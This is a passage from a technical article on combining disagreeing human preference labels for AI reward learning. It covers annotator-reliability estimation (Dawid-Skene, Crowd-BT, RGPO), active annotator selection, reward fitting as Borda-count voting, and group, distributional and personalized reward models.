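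Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which an annotator with accuracy p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. The weight is 2.20 for the first annotator and 0.41 for each of the others. Six people with an accuracy of 0.6 would all have to choose B to outweigh the one who chose A. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. Using the accuracies themselves as weights would work much less well. In this example, B would win by 1.2 to 0.9.

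### Accuracy without an answer key

An expert could mark a sample of everyone's labels, but that is expensive, and it turns out that agreement between annotators already contains much of the information. If two people with accuracies p and q make independent mistakes, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. These rates give three equations with three unknowns, which we can solve without knowing any of the correct answers. One solution is an accuracy of 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Cleo. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 fit equally well, because reversing every annotator's answers doesn't change how often they agree. The calculation therefore only works if annotators are, on the whole, better than chance.

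Real batches have many annotators who each see different pairs. The standard method for estimating their reliability comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which aimed to estimate errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. The method alternates between estimating the correct answers and each annotator's accuracy.

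1. Give each pair a provisional answer, such as the share of votes for each response.
2. Treat these answers as the truth and calculate each annotator's accuracy. A pair with a 70% chance of A counts as 0.7 of a pair whose answer is A and 0.3 of a pair whose answer is B.
3. Use the new accuracies to recalculate the chance of each answer, as in the example with the 80% result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

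In the full version, each annotator has a separate error rate for each possible true answer. With A, B and ties, these rates form a three-by-three table for each person, called a confusion matrix. The table can show that someone calls a tie whenever a choice is difficult. The method also estimates how common each answer is. Every pass makes the recorded labels at least as probable as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the starting point matters.

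The tables don't account for how hard each pair is to judge. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the method fails to capture how real ratings are distributed, and they add a difficulty parameter for each item. In iterated reward learning, an annotator who joins in the fourth round sees closer pairs than one who worked only in the first, and may look less accurate for that reason alone.

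### Adding accuracy to the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid and Skene's method treats every pair as a separate question. If A beat B and B beat C, it learns nothing about A and C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, fixed this by putting annotator accuracy into the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, Crowd-BT, annotator k picks A over B with probability

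η(k)P + (1 − η(k))(1 − P)

where P is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability and η(k) is the annotator's accuracy. This is the earlier formula for flipped labels, but with a separate flip rate, 1 − η(k), for each person. At η = 0.5 the result is 50% whatever the scores are, so a guesser's labels have no effect on the fit. Below 0.5, the model reads the labels in reverse.

Fitting also alternates between estimating the scores with the accuracies fixed and estimating the accuracies with the scores fixed, usually starting from η = 1 for every annotator. The score of an item that never loses would grow without limit, so Chen and colleagues added an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one.

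The test used 100 simulated objects, with ten annotators labelling each of 400 pairs. The table shows the share of all pairs that each method ranked correctly. In the last column, the fit started from each annotator's score on five pairs with known answers.

| Average accuracy of annotators | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from η = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from known answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
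| 91% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 17% | 14% | 12% | 88% |

The strong result in the third row is possible because the 50% average combines good annotators with people who are usually wrong, and both groups are informative once the model can distinguish them. In the last two rows, the fit that started from η = 1 found the mirror-image solution and ranked nearly everything backwards. Five known answers per person were enough to prevent this.

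Chen and colleagues also varied how they divided 4,000 simulated labels among pairs. Crowd-BT ranked 95.5% of pairs correctly with one label on each of 4,000 pairs, 89.3% with ten labels on each of 400, and 79.3% with twenty on each of 200. Its estimates of annotator accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values in all three cases. It didn't need several labels per pair because the same 100 objects appeared in many different pairs. Responses in a language-model dataset usually appear in only one comparison each, so the reward model has to connect the pairs instead. If that model is large enough to memorise the labels, every annotator will look accurate, so it seems safer to estimate accuracies on pairs it hasn't trained on.

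On real data, Crowd-BT helped only modestly. In 12,728 comparisons, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting lowered the figure to 66.9%, probably because it turns a three-to-two split into one certain win. The annotators were already fairly good, which left little room for improvement. Crowd-BT also rated about half of them as perfect, but they averaged only 20 labels each, so those ratings should not be taken literally.

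### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues brought these estimates into language-model training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026). Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), works with DPO and related methods.

RGPO first runs Dawid and Skene's procedure on labels of A, B or tie. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their chances of saying A when the answer is A, B when it is B, and tie when it is a tie. An annotator who guesses evenly among the three labels would score 0.33. The method then gives each pair its most probable answer, drops the pairs whose answer is a tie, and trains on the rest.

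It also gives each remaining pair a weight that depends on how far the annotators agreed. RGPO ignores tie votes, adds up the reliability scores on each side, and converts the totals to shares P and 1 − P. Then

consistency s = 1 + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½(1 + tanh(s/λ))

The consistency is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and λ sets how sharply the weight depends on it. The weight multiplies the pair's loss, so it also scales the gradient that the pair contributes to the policy update. With λ = 1 and four equally reliable annotators, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.59 for three against one and 0.50 for two against two. An evenly split pair therefore still has 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

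Oddly, this step makes RGPO train most cautiously on the pairs where knowing the annotators' reliability changed the answer, because it weights annotators by their scores instead of the log-odds of those scores. In the earlier example of one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 against two with 0.6, RGPO's first step would favour A, at roughly 80%. But A's share of the reliability is only 0.9/2.1, or 43%, so the pair gets a weight of 0.51, close to the minimum. If the first annotator's accuracy were 0.99, A would be 98% likely and the weight would still be about 0.50.

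Huang and colleagues used the helpfulness labels from MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 people) and from the part of HelpSteer2 that keeps individual ratings (11,824 pairs). They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO, IPO and SimPO, a DPO variant whose formula omits the starting policy. The baselines weighted all annotators equally. The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, both judged by a language model.

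| Data | Method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original model | 30.3% | 36.9% | 49.1% | 74.4% |
| MultiPref | DPO → with RGPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref | SimPO → with RGPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| MultiPref | IPO → with RGPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
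| HelpSteer2 | DPO → with RGPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 35.0% → 36.7% | 44.3% → 46.4% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO → with RGPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 26.1% | 31.0% → 38.5% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO → with RGPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 40.0% → 41.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

The paper describes RGPO's gains as consistent. Including the unadjusted AlpacaEval scores, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results and lowered four. The paper marks 15 of the improvements as statistically significant, ten of them for SimPO. The largest gains were with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had badly damaged the model. There, RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, still well short of the 36.9% it scored before any preference training. For Qwen, every method trained on HelpSteer2 lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score, with or without RGPO. The typical gain was one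 to three points for DPO and IPO, which didn't damage the models as badly as SimPO did.

Most of that gain seems to come from the reliability estimates, not the weights. With DPO and Llama on MultiPref, the estimates alone raised the length-adjusted score from 35.6% to 37.5%, and adding the weights raised it to 38.3%. The weights alone gave 35.8% and lowered the Arena-Hard score. When the raw consistency s was used as the weight, an evenly split pair got a weight of 0 and a three-to-one pair only 0.19, and the whole improvement disappeared. Huang and colleagues attribute this to weaker training overall, because the average weight was so low.

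The estimates also changed which pairs were used for training. A simple vote produced ties on 12% of MultiPref pairs, while RGPO produced ties on 29% and dropped them. Perhaps any method that removed another sixth of the data, starting with the most disputed pairs, would have helped as much. Huang and colleagues tried removing the pairs on which MultiPref's annotators said they were least confident. This gave about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of it on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, so filtering probably explains some but not all of the benefit. A better test would drop the same number of pairs as RGPO, choosing those with the closest simple votes.

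They note that they trained only models of at most 8 billion parameters, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the full model. They also note that they tested on only two datasets, because they found very few public ones with several labels per comparison. One of the two, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each rating, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator. For example, everyone who came first on a pair counted as the same person. The six positions got different reliability scores, from 0.48 to 0.70. But later positions exist only for responses that received many ratings, so the scores could differ because of the pairs and not the people. The HelpSteer2 results are therefore weak evidence that estimating individual reliability works.

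### Choosing whom to ask

Researchers can also use accuracy estimates to choose who labels the next pair. A majority vote needs about 40 independent annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 to be right 90% of the time, so a single annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 may be good value even at many times the pay.

But the most accurate annotator isn't always the most informative. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, described annotators with a different number, β, which they call rationality. The chance of picking the better response is

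P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × reward gap))

An annotator with a low β makes mistakes on close pairs but few on obvious ones, whereas one with a low η in Crowd-BT makes mistakes on both. For example, at a reward gap of 10, an annotator with η = 0.9 errs 10% of the time, while one with β = 0.5 errs less than 1% of the time. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with models that give each annotator a precision, which plays a similar role to β.

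Occasional mistakes help estimate the size of a gap, as upsets do in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, but an annotator with a very high β makes almost none. Each answer gives β²P(1 − P) of information about the gap's size. For a gap of 1, this is 0.42 at β = 2 but only 0.005 at β = 10. It is highest for an annotator who picks the better response about 92% of the time.

Barnett and colleagues built a selection rule on this idea. For each randomly chosen pair, the rule calculates how close the reward estimate would be to the truth, on average, after each annotator's answer, and selects the annotator who would bring it closest. They tested it on made-up restaurants with three features, using 21 simulated annotators with β between 0 and 4. Over 100 questions, the rule beat always asking the annotator with the highest β, always asking one with β = 1, and choosing at random. It selected high-β annotators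 first, to determine which features were good or bad, and lower-β ones later, to determine how much each feature mattered.

The test assumed that each annotator's β was known in advance and was the same for every question, and that all annotators shared one reward and cost the same to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds annotator costs and lets the system decide whether to ask at all. At each step, the system plans several steps ahead and either acts on what it has learned so far or pays an annotator for a comparison. The paper also shows how to estimate β from past answers.

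In the main experiment, the system recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. It earned more than systems that asked questions for only the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, and much more when it could choose the professor than when it was assigned one at random. These comparisons favor the method because two of the professors were almost useless, and real annotators rarely differ so much in reliability. The professor with a β of 0 answered at random, and the one with a β of 0.01 would pick the better item only 52% of the time with relevance scores of 8 and 1, the largest difference in the paper's example. Random assignment therefore wasted two questions in three, and the systems that stopped early always asked the professor with a β of 0.01.

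A second experiment, on vaccine trials, replaced annotators with COVID-19 tests that differed in price and accuracy. A system that never tested anyone earned slightly more on average, probably because it saved the cost of testing, but it never identified the best vaccine. Whether information is worth paying for depends on how long the system will use it.

When annotators' accuracies are unknown, some questions must be used to estimate them. Chen and colleagues chose the pair and the annotator together, giving extra weight to questions that would reveal an annotator's accuracy. On the reading passages, this method reached 98% of the best accuracy with 1,400 labels. Without the extra weight it needed 1,850, because the program kept sending difficult pairs to poor annotators. Random choice needed 7,250, though much of that difference comes from choosing better pairs rather than better annotators.

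### Consistent minorities and copied answers

All of these methods measure accuracy against an answer inferred from the crowd, so they can treat an unusual view as carelessness. Suppose 70% of annotators like brief answers and 30% like detailed ones, length decides a third of the pairs, and everyone agrees about the rest. Everyone also makes slips on 10% of pairs. If the inferred answers follow the majority, the majority's measured accuracy is about 90% and the minority's is about 63%, because the method counts nearly all of the minority's choices about length as mistakes. If each label is weighted by the log-odds of its annotator's accuracy, a minority label gets about a quarter of the weight of a majority one, so on a pair decided by length, one majority vote outweighs three opposing minority votes.

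The problem is worse if length decides most pairs, because the minority's accuracy then falls below 50% and Crowd-BT inverts their labels, counting them as extra votes for brief answers. RGPO also assumes that each comparison has one hidden true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but the effect on the minority's weight is the same.

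Repeated questions can reveal the problem, and so can low scorers who agree with one another more often than independent mistakes would explain. In the example, two minority annotators would agree on 82% of pairs, but two annotators who made independent mistakes at 63% accuracy would agree on only 54%.

The opposite error happens when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose two people with an accuracy of 60% always give identical answers, perhaps because both paste the question into the same chatbot, and a third person is independent and has an accuracy of 90%. The first two agree with each other on every pair and with the third person on 58% of pairs. With these figures, the equations used for Ana, Ben and Cleo estimate an accuracy of 100% for the first two and 58% for the third. A shared shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, has a similar but milder effect.

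With three annotators, the false solution fits the data perfectly, but adding a fourth can expose it. If the newcomer is independent and has an accuracy of 0.8, the two honest annotators agree on 74% of pairs, whereas they would agree on only 51% if the copiers were perfect. Checking every annotator on a few pairs with known answers is simpler and also guards against the mirror-image solution, but it won't catch mistakes that annotators share with whoever wrote the answer key.

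Very low scores can also come from too little data. RGPO gave most MultiPref annotators scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that the few who scored below 0.4 were mainly people who had labelled very few pairs. An accuracy of 80% estimated from 20 labels has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, even when the right answers are known. Bayesian methods such as the one in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) can help by starting from an assumption about what annotators are usually like. For example, if everyone starts with eight imaginary correct labels and two imaginary wrong ones, a person who labels one of three real pairs correctly has an estimated accuracy of 69% instead of 33%.

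Most of these checks need data that developers often don't keep. Even in MultiPref, which has annotator identities and four labels per comparison, individual annotators have few comparisons in common. If the comparisons were assigned at random, any two annotators would share only two or three, far too few to tell whether they copy each other or share a minority view. A developer who plans to estimate reliability could give everyone the same 50 comparisons, scattered through their other work, and store a pseudonym with every label. If an expert also answered those 50, the developer could estimate each person's accuracy to within about 11 percentage points.

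## Learning from annotators who want different things

Some disagreement remains after every check for error, and weighting annotators by reliability doesn't help with it. The developer has to decide how to combine the annotators' views, and fitting a single reward model is already one such decision, even if no one intended it.

### One reward model as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a reward model ranks responses when it is fitted to annotators who disagree. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

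Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change in the reward of any response y makes no difference to it. This requires

average over z of 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of the share who prefer y to z

where z is a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side rises with r(y), in the same way for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

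Suppose 55% of annotators rank response A above B and B above C, while the other 45% rank B above C and C above A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

B gets the highest fitted reward, though a majority of annotators prefer A to B. Its reward is 0.53 above A's, which predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45% do. If the policy starts out equally likely to give any of the three and trains with τ = 0.1, it ends up giving B more than 99% of the time. But if C never appears in the comparisons, A's reward is 0.20 above B's and the policy gives A 88% of the time, even though every annotator's preference between A and B is the same as before.

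B may be the right answer. A is the Condorcet winner, which means it beats every other response head to head, but 45% of annotators like it least, while B is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and mention the usual complaint that this rewards bland responses. The dependence on C is harder to defend, because C is nobody's first choice.

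Even a small share of C can have this effect. If developers draw both responses in each comparison at random from the same pool, B wins whenever C makes up more than 10% of it. For example, A wins when one of 20 responses is C, but B wins if developers add two paraphrases of C, making three of 22. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses as well as on what people like.

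This matters in practice when feedback is repeated, because each round changes the pool. In the example, one round of training with τ = 0.5 cuts C from a third of the policy's responses to about 3%. A routine choice about which labels to keep can then decide whose view prevails. A overtakes B if the developers refit the reward model on new comparisons alone, but B may stay ahead if they also keep the first round's labels.

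### How much people care

A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises US students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from wealthier families. Suppose that leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to each of the 80% who don't need it, and including it is worth 20 points to each of the 20% who do. Including it is better on average, with 4 points against 0.8. But 80% of annotators vote against it, so the fitted reward favours leaving it out by 1.39.

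More labels won't fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The fit does match that ranking when individual differences behave like random noise of the same size around every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about it are much more extreme than opinions about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that following average benefit gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

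*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large the loss can get. It gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assumes that people choose by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, in which β multiplies the utility difference. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. At β = 5 the exact limit is about 2.5, so for every method there is some population in which it achieves only about 40% of the best attainable average utility.

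RLHF and DPO do worse, with distortion of at least about β when there is no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point. With a limit on KL divergence from that starting point, distortion can grow exponentially in β. If developers also choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, it can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β. The researchers constructed these as worst cases, so they don't measure how much a typical chatbot loses, but they show that a reward model can fit its labels as well as possible and still serve the average user badly.

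### A distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should at least report where people differ. Their method outputs a range of possible rewards for each response. In the simpler version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the chance of preferring A to B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward values. Either way, a response that splits opinion gets a wide distribution, and more labels don't narrow it. The method also yields r², the share of all variation in reward that the text of the responses accounts for. The rest comes from things the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator was.

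They tested it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. r² was 0.53 with the two kinds combined and the instructions hidden from the model, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. They then gave the reward models pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts. The cautious score in the table is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution, so responses that some annotators might strongly dislike get lower scores.

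| Reward model trained on the combined labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several reward values, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several reward values, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit comes entirely from the caution, because the average scores did worse than those of an ordinary reward model. The results cover only how reward models score responses, so they don't show what a policy trained on those models would do. The two groups of labels differed because the annotators had different instructions. A developer would normally have a record of those instructions and could train a separate reward model for each group.

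When annotators want different things, a distribution is most useful as a warning that a response is divisive. It doesn't show who likes the response, and random slips and changes of mood can also widen it. The formula adds the two variances as if the rewards of A and B were independent, so it doesn't capture that the people who love brief answers are the ones who dislike detailed ones.

### Separate rewards for groups

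The next step is to find the groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this by fitting several reward models at once, using an alternating procedure much like Dawid and Skene's.

1. Start with one reward model for each expected group.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that makes their labels most probable.
3. Refit each model to the labels of the annotators assigned to it.
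4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The algorithm then trains the policy on a max-min objective. At each step, it calculates the current policy's average reward under each group's model and improves the policy for the group whose average is lowest.

To show what a single reward does, they had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes.

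| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the minority made up one third of the annotators, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. With separate reward models, the procedure sorted all the simulated annotators correctly after four passes.

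They then trained policies for three such pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained policy to the original model. The first figure in each cell is for the first group, which is the majority in the 10-to-1 column.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 | Single reward, 1 to 1 | Max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
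| P2 | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
| P3 | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

The middle column is a fairer comparison for max-min training than the 10-to-1 column, because the max-min reward models apparently came from evenly divided annotators. Max-min training looks very good against the 10-to-1 column, but against the middle column the worse-off group gains only between 1 and 6 points, on a test of just 50 prompts. An earlier experiment with GPT-2 had a more striking result. Four fifths of the labels favoured positive film reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, whereas max-min training produced positive, short ones. However, those two preferences are compatible, so one policy could satisfy both groups.

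When groups want conflicting things, the max-min policy doesn't depend on how large each group is, which not everyone would accept. Suppose one group wants brief answers, the other wants detailed ones, and each gains 1 point from getting its way. The policy gives brief answers half the time and detailed answers the other half, whether the smaller group is 40% of people or 1%.

It is also hard to decide which group is worst off. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model wouldn't affect how well it fits the labels, but it would make that group look better off, so training would serve the other groups instead. The published algorithm compares the groups' rewards directly, so a developer would first have to choose a common zero and scale, which is an ethical judgement that can't be derived from the labels. *MPO* (2025) lists two practical problems: balancing competing objectives makes training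 unstable, and using several reward models with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing.

### A reward for each person

Groups may not be the right unit. Someone can want brief answers about cooking and detailed ones about tax. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) conditions the reward on the individual. An encoder network summarises a few of a person's past comparisons as a short list of numbers, z, with an estimate of the uncertainty in z. The reward model scores a response using the text and z. The two networks train together on everyone's labels, with a penalty that keeps z close to a standard distribution. For a new user, the system infers z from the answers to a few questions, without further training.

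The table shows accuracy in predicting simulated users' choices. In the Pets data, two users disagree about the middle places in a ranking of four animals. In the other datasets, each user always picks the response with the higher score on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Reward model | Pets, disputed pairs (GPT-2) | Two users (GPT-2) | Two users (Llama 2) | Four users (GPT-2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
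| Ordinary | 63.3% | 49.8% | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| Distribution of rewards | 70.6% | 49.6% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| Conditioned on the person | 100% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 61.5% |

The ordinary reward model could hardly have done better with two users, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed. The advantage also shrank a lot between two users and four, which is more worrying because real populations don't divide neatly into four types. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they invented their users because no large, realistic dataset of divergent preferences existed.

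The method was fairly robust to errors. It still beat the alternatives when a quarter of a user's answers were reversed. When half were reversed, the answers carried no information, and the method's accuracy dropped to that of an ordinary reward model. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number of questions the method needed.

Training a policy on these rewards ran into the problem of scale again, because the fitted rewards were far larger for some values of z than for others. Poddar and colleagues replaced each response's reward with the average probability that this person would prefer it to the others in the data. That works, but it is a Borda count for one person, so the result again depends on which responses are in the data.

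Later work has mostly extended the idea. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapted the method to general preference data, but still needs several labelled pairs from each user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also feeds the inferred z to the policy, which learns to behave differently for different people instead of relying on a description of the user in the prompt.

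### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

If fitting a reward is a kind of voting, developers could choose the voting rule by the properties they want it to have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examines two such properties. Pareto optimality requires that A rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking to agree with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists. Borda count fails pairwise majority consistency, as the example with A, B and C shows. A linear reward, which multiplies each feature of a response by a fixed weight and adds up the results, can fail even Pareto optimality.

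A linear reward fitted to annotators who disagree can contradict a preference they all share. Suppose 80% of annotators like long answers, 20% like short ones, and all of them like accuracy but care less about it than about length. In the first kind of comparison, one answer is one unit longer and equally accurate, and 80% prefer it. In the second, one answer is four units longer and one unit more accurate, and again 80% prefer it, because annotators care more about length. To fit both, a linear reward has to give each unit of length 1.39 and each unit of accuracy −4.16. It then scores the less accurate of two equally long answers higher, though every annotator would prefer the more accurate one. Comparisons of answers that differ only in accuracy would correct this, but only if they made up more than about 5% of the batch.

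Large reward models are more flexible than linear ones, so they may not make the same error often. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that the linear case is more realistic when the voters are a few written principles instead of people, as in training based on a constitution. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model to study what must be given up to impose the two properties.

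One rule that satisfies both is based on Copeland's method, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already use something like it unintentionally, because replacing the labels on each pair with the majority choice before fitting has the same effect. But a 55% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one. Since B never beats A in the replaced labels, the fitted gap between them has no upper limit, and the policy will favour A entirely even though 45% of people prefer B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that ordinary RLHF also respects majorities when each pair has a single label. But the majority is then presumably just the one person who labelled the pair, and in 45% of batches that person would prefer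 B to A.

Sometimes no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair. If a third of annotators rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a cycle to show that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons are in the data. If the data include only the first two pairs, for instance, A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. But when people rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%, so the result must depend on other conditions, probably including a large number of responses.

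Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not fitting a reward. It treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response more people prefer, and looks for a policy that no rival can beat on average. If a Condorcet winner exists, the policy always gives that response, so in the first example it gives A however often C appears. In the three-way cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning's distortion is about β/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee, regardless of how developers choose the pairs or how far the policy may move. Its weakness is the opposite of Borda's, since it always gives the response that a majority prefers, even when that majority is bare.

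*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that the policy reflect each view in proportion to how many people hold it. The table compares each approach's target in the first example. The max-min target assumes that everyone's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0.

| Approach | Policy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward, all pairs compared equally | B |
| Majority vote on each pair, then a reward | A |
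| Nash learning | A |
| Max-min over two groups | B two thirds of the time, A one third |
| Proportional | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| A reward for each person | A for 55% of people, B for 45% |

The last two rows contain the same percentages, but the results for users are very different. People get their favourite about half the time under the proportional policy, whereas they would always get it with personal rewards that worked perfectly.

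### One reward or several?

One reason to use a single shared reward is that splitting the data can leave too little for each group. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model needs at least about 2,000 comparisons, so dividing 10,000 labels among ten groups, or 1,000 each, could leave all ten with useless models. Conditioning one model on the person avoids this because most of what it learns is shared across users, but it still needs answers from every user.

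The number of answers needed from each user depends on how much people differ. Suppose there are two types of user who disagree on a third of all pairs, and everyone makes mistakes on 10%. One answer to a disputed pair identifies the user's type with 90% confidence, and two consistent answers raise this to 99%. Identifying the type would therefore take only two or three answers if the questions were well chosen, or six to nine if they were random. This is manageable for two types, but the number grows with each further way users can differ.

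The more serious objection is that a flexible model will infer preferences that users don't have. If a user has no view on the disputed pairs and guesses on five of them, one side must get at least one more vote than the other, so the same calculation will always assign at least 90% probability to one type. A personal reward would also reproduce a person's consistent mistakes, such as a preference for confident falsehoods, whereas a shared reward might dilute them.

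One argument for using a single reward model is accountability. Anyone with access to the model can test it on difficult cases and criticise the results, which isn't possible for a million personal variations. But a shared reward is only accountable if its developers say how it settles disagreements. Halpern and colleagues object that standard training hides the choice of the rule for doing this inside what looks like a statistical procedure. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes a similar objection, and treats the known failures of Borda count, such as its sensitivity to similar options, as failures of alignment.

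The best approach probably depends on the kind of disagreement. Length, tone and technical level mostly affect the person asking, and they account for much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, so personal rewards seem worthwhile there. Whether to help with a dangerous request also affects other people, whose preferences aren't reflected in the user's z. For such questions, a shared reward based on a rule that the developers have chosen and published seems better. Neither approach has been tested convincingly on real people, since the main experiments with group and personal rewards used simulated annotators.

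### Annotators who misreport what they want

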